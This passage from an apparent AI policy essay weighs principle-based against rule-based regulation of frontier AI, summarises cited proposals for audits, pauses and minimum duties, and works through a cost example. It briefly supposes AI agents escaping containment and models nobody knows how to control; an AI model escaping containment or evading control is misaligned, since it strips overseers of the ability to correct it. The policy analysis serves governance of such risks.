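Speed also affects how a government should write the duties. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" stays relevant as technology changes, but a developer may not know what it requires. A specific rule, such as a requirement to run a particular test, is clearer and easier to enforce, but it can soon become outdated and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

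*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers apply them, while the government urgently builds its own expertise. Rules would gradually replace the principles as knowledge grows. The right mix can differ between duties, and some duties could be specific from the start.

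Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to invent better ones
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
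- frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty

Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules. Most of the assumptions still look sound in late 2026. The hardest to satisfy is that regulators can judge what companies do, since even the European AI Office has a small enforcement team. A vague principle constrains companies only lightly when few people enforce it. The last assumption is also doubtful, because even a rich developer can struggle to learn what officials will accept, as Anthropic did in June.

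A graduated response seems to need specific procedural rules before it needs specific safety standards. A government may not know the best way to contain an AI agent, but it can already decide how soon a company must report an escape, who will examine the report, and how long a suspension can last. Bank supervisors' slow escalation suggests that leaving these matters to judgement leads to harmful delays. The safety standards can begin as principles and become more precise as evaluators learn which safeguards work.

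### A strict minimum with steps above it

Most of these proposals combine elements of a single regime and a graduated response. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, recommend a treaty that would require every developer above a compute threshold to undergo audits of its models, security and management. A network of government institutes could then pause development if the audits revealed an unacceptable risk.

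The worked example shows why such a mixture could be attractive. If compulsory testing and reporting raise the share of dangerous models that officials catch from 50% to 80%, the cost of the graduated response falls from 63.4 to 35.2. These duties could then cost as much as 24.8 per model before the whole system cost more than strict rules. They would be worth more if they also prevented some accidents directly.

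A good set of minimum requirements would include duties that are useful however dangerous a model turns out to be, such as securing the weights, sealing test environments, admitting outside evaluators and reporting incidents. It could also require prior permission for a few irreversible acts, the clearest being publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply similar caution to using a much stronger model to build its successors. For most other decisions, officials could respond to evidence and undo their mistakes.

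Supporters of light rules will suspect that such a minimum would grow every year. Their worry is strengthened by a difficulty that Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a law aimed at dangerous models has to cover them before anyone has established which ones are dangerous. A high spending threshold would protect small companies, and regular review could remove duties that had proved useless. Supporters of a pause object more fundamentally that no minimum makes a model safe if nobody knows how to control it. If they are right, better monitoring would mainly help a government see sooner that it had to stop development.
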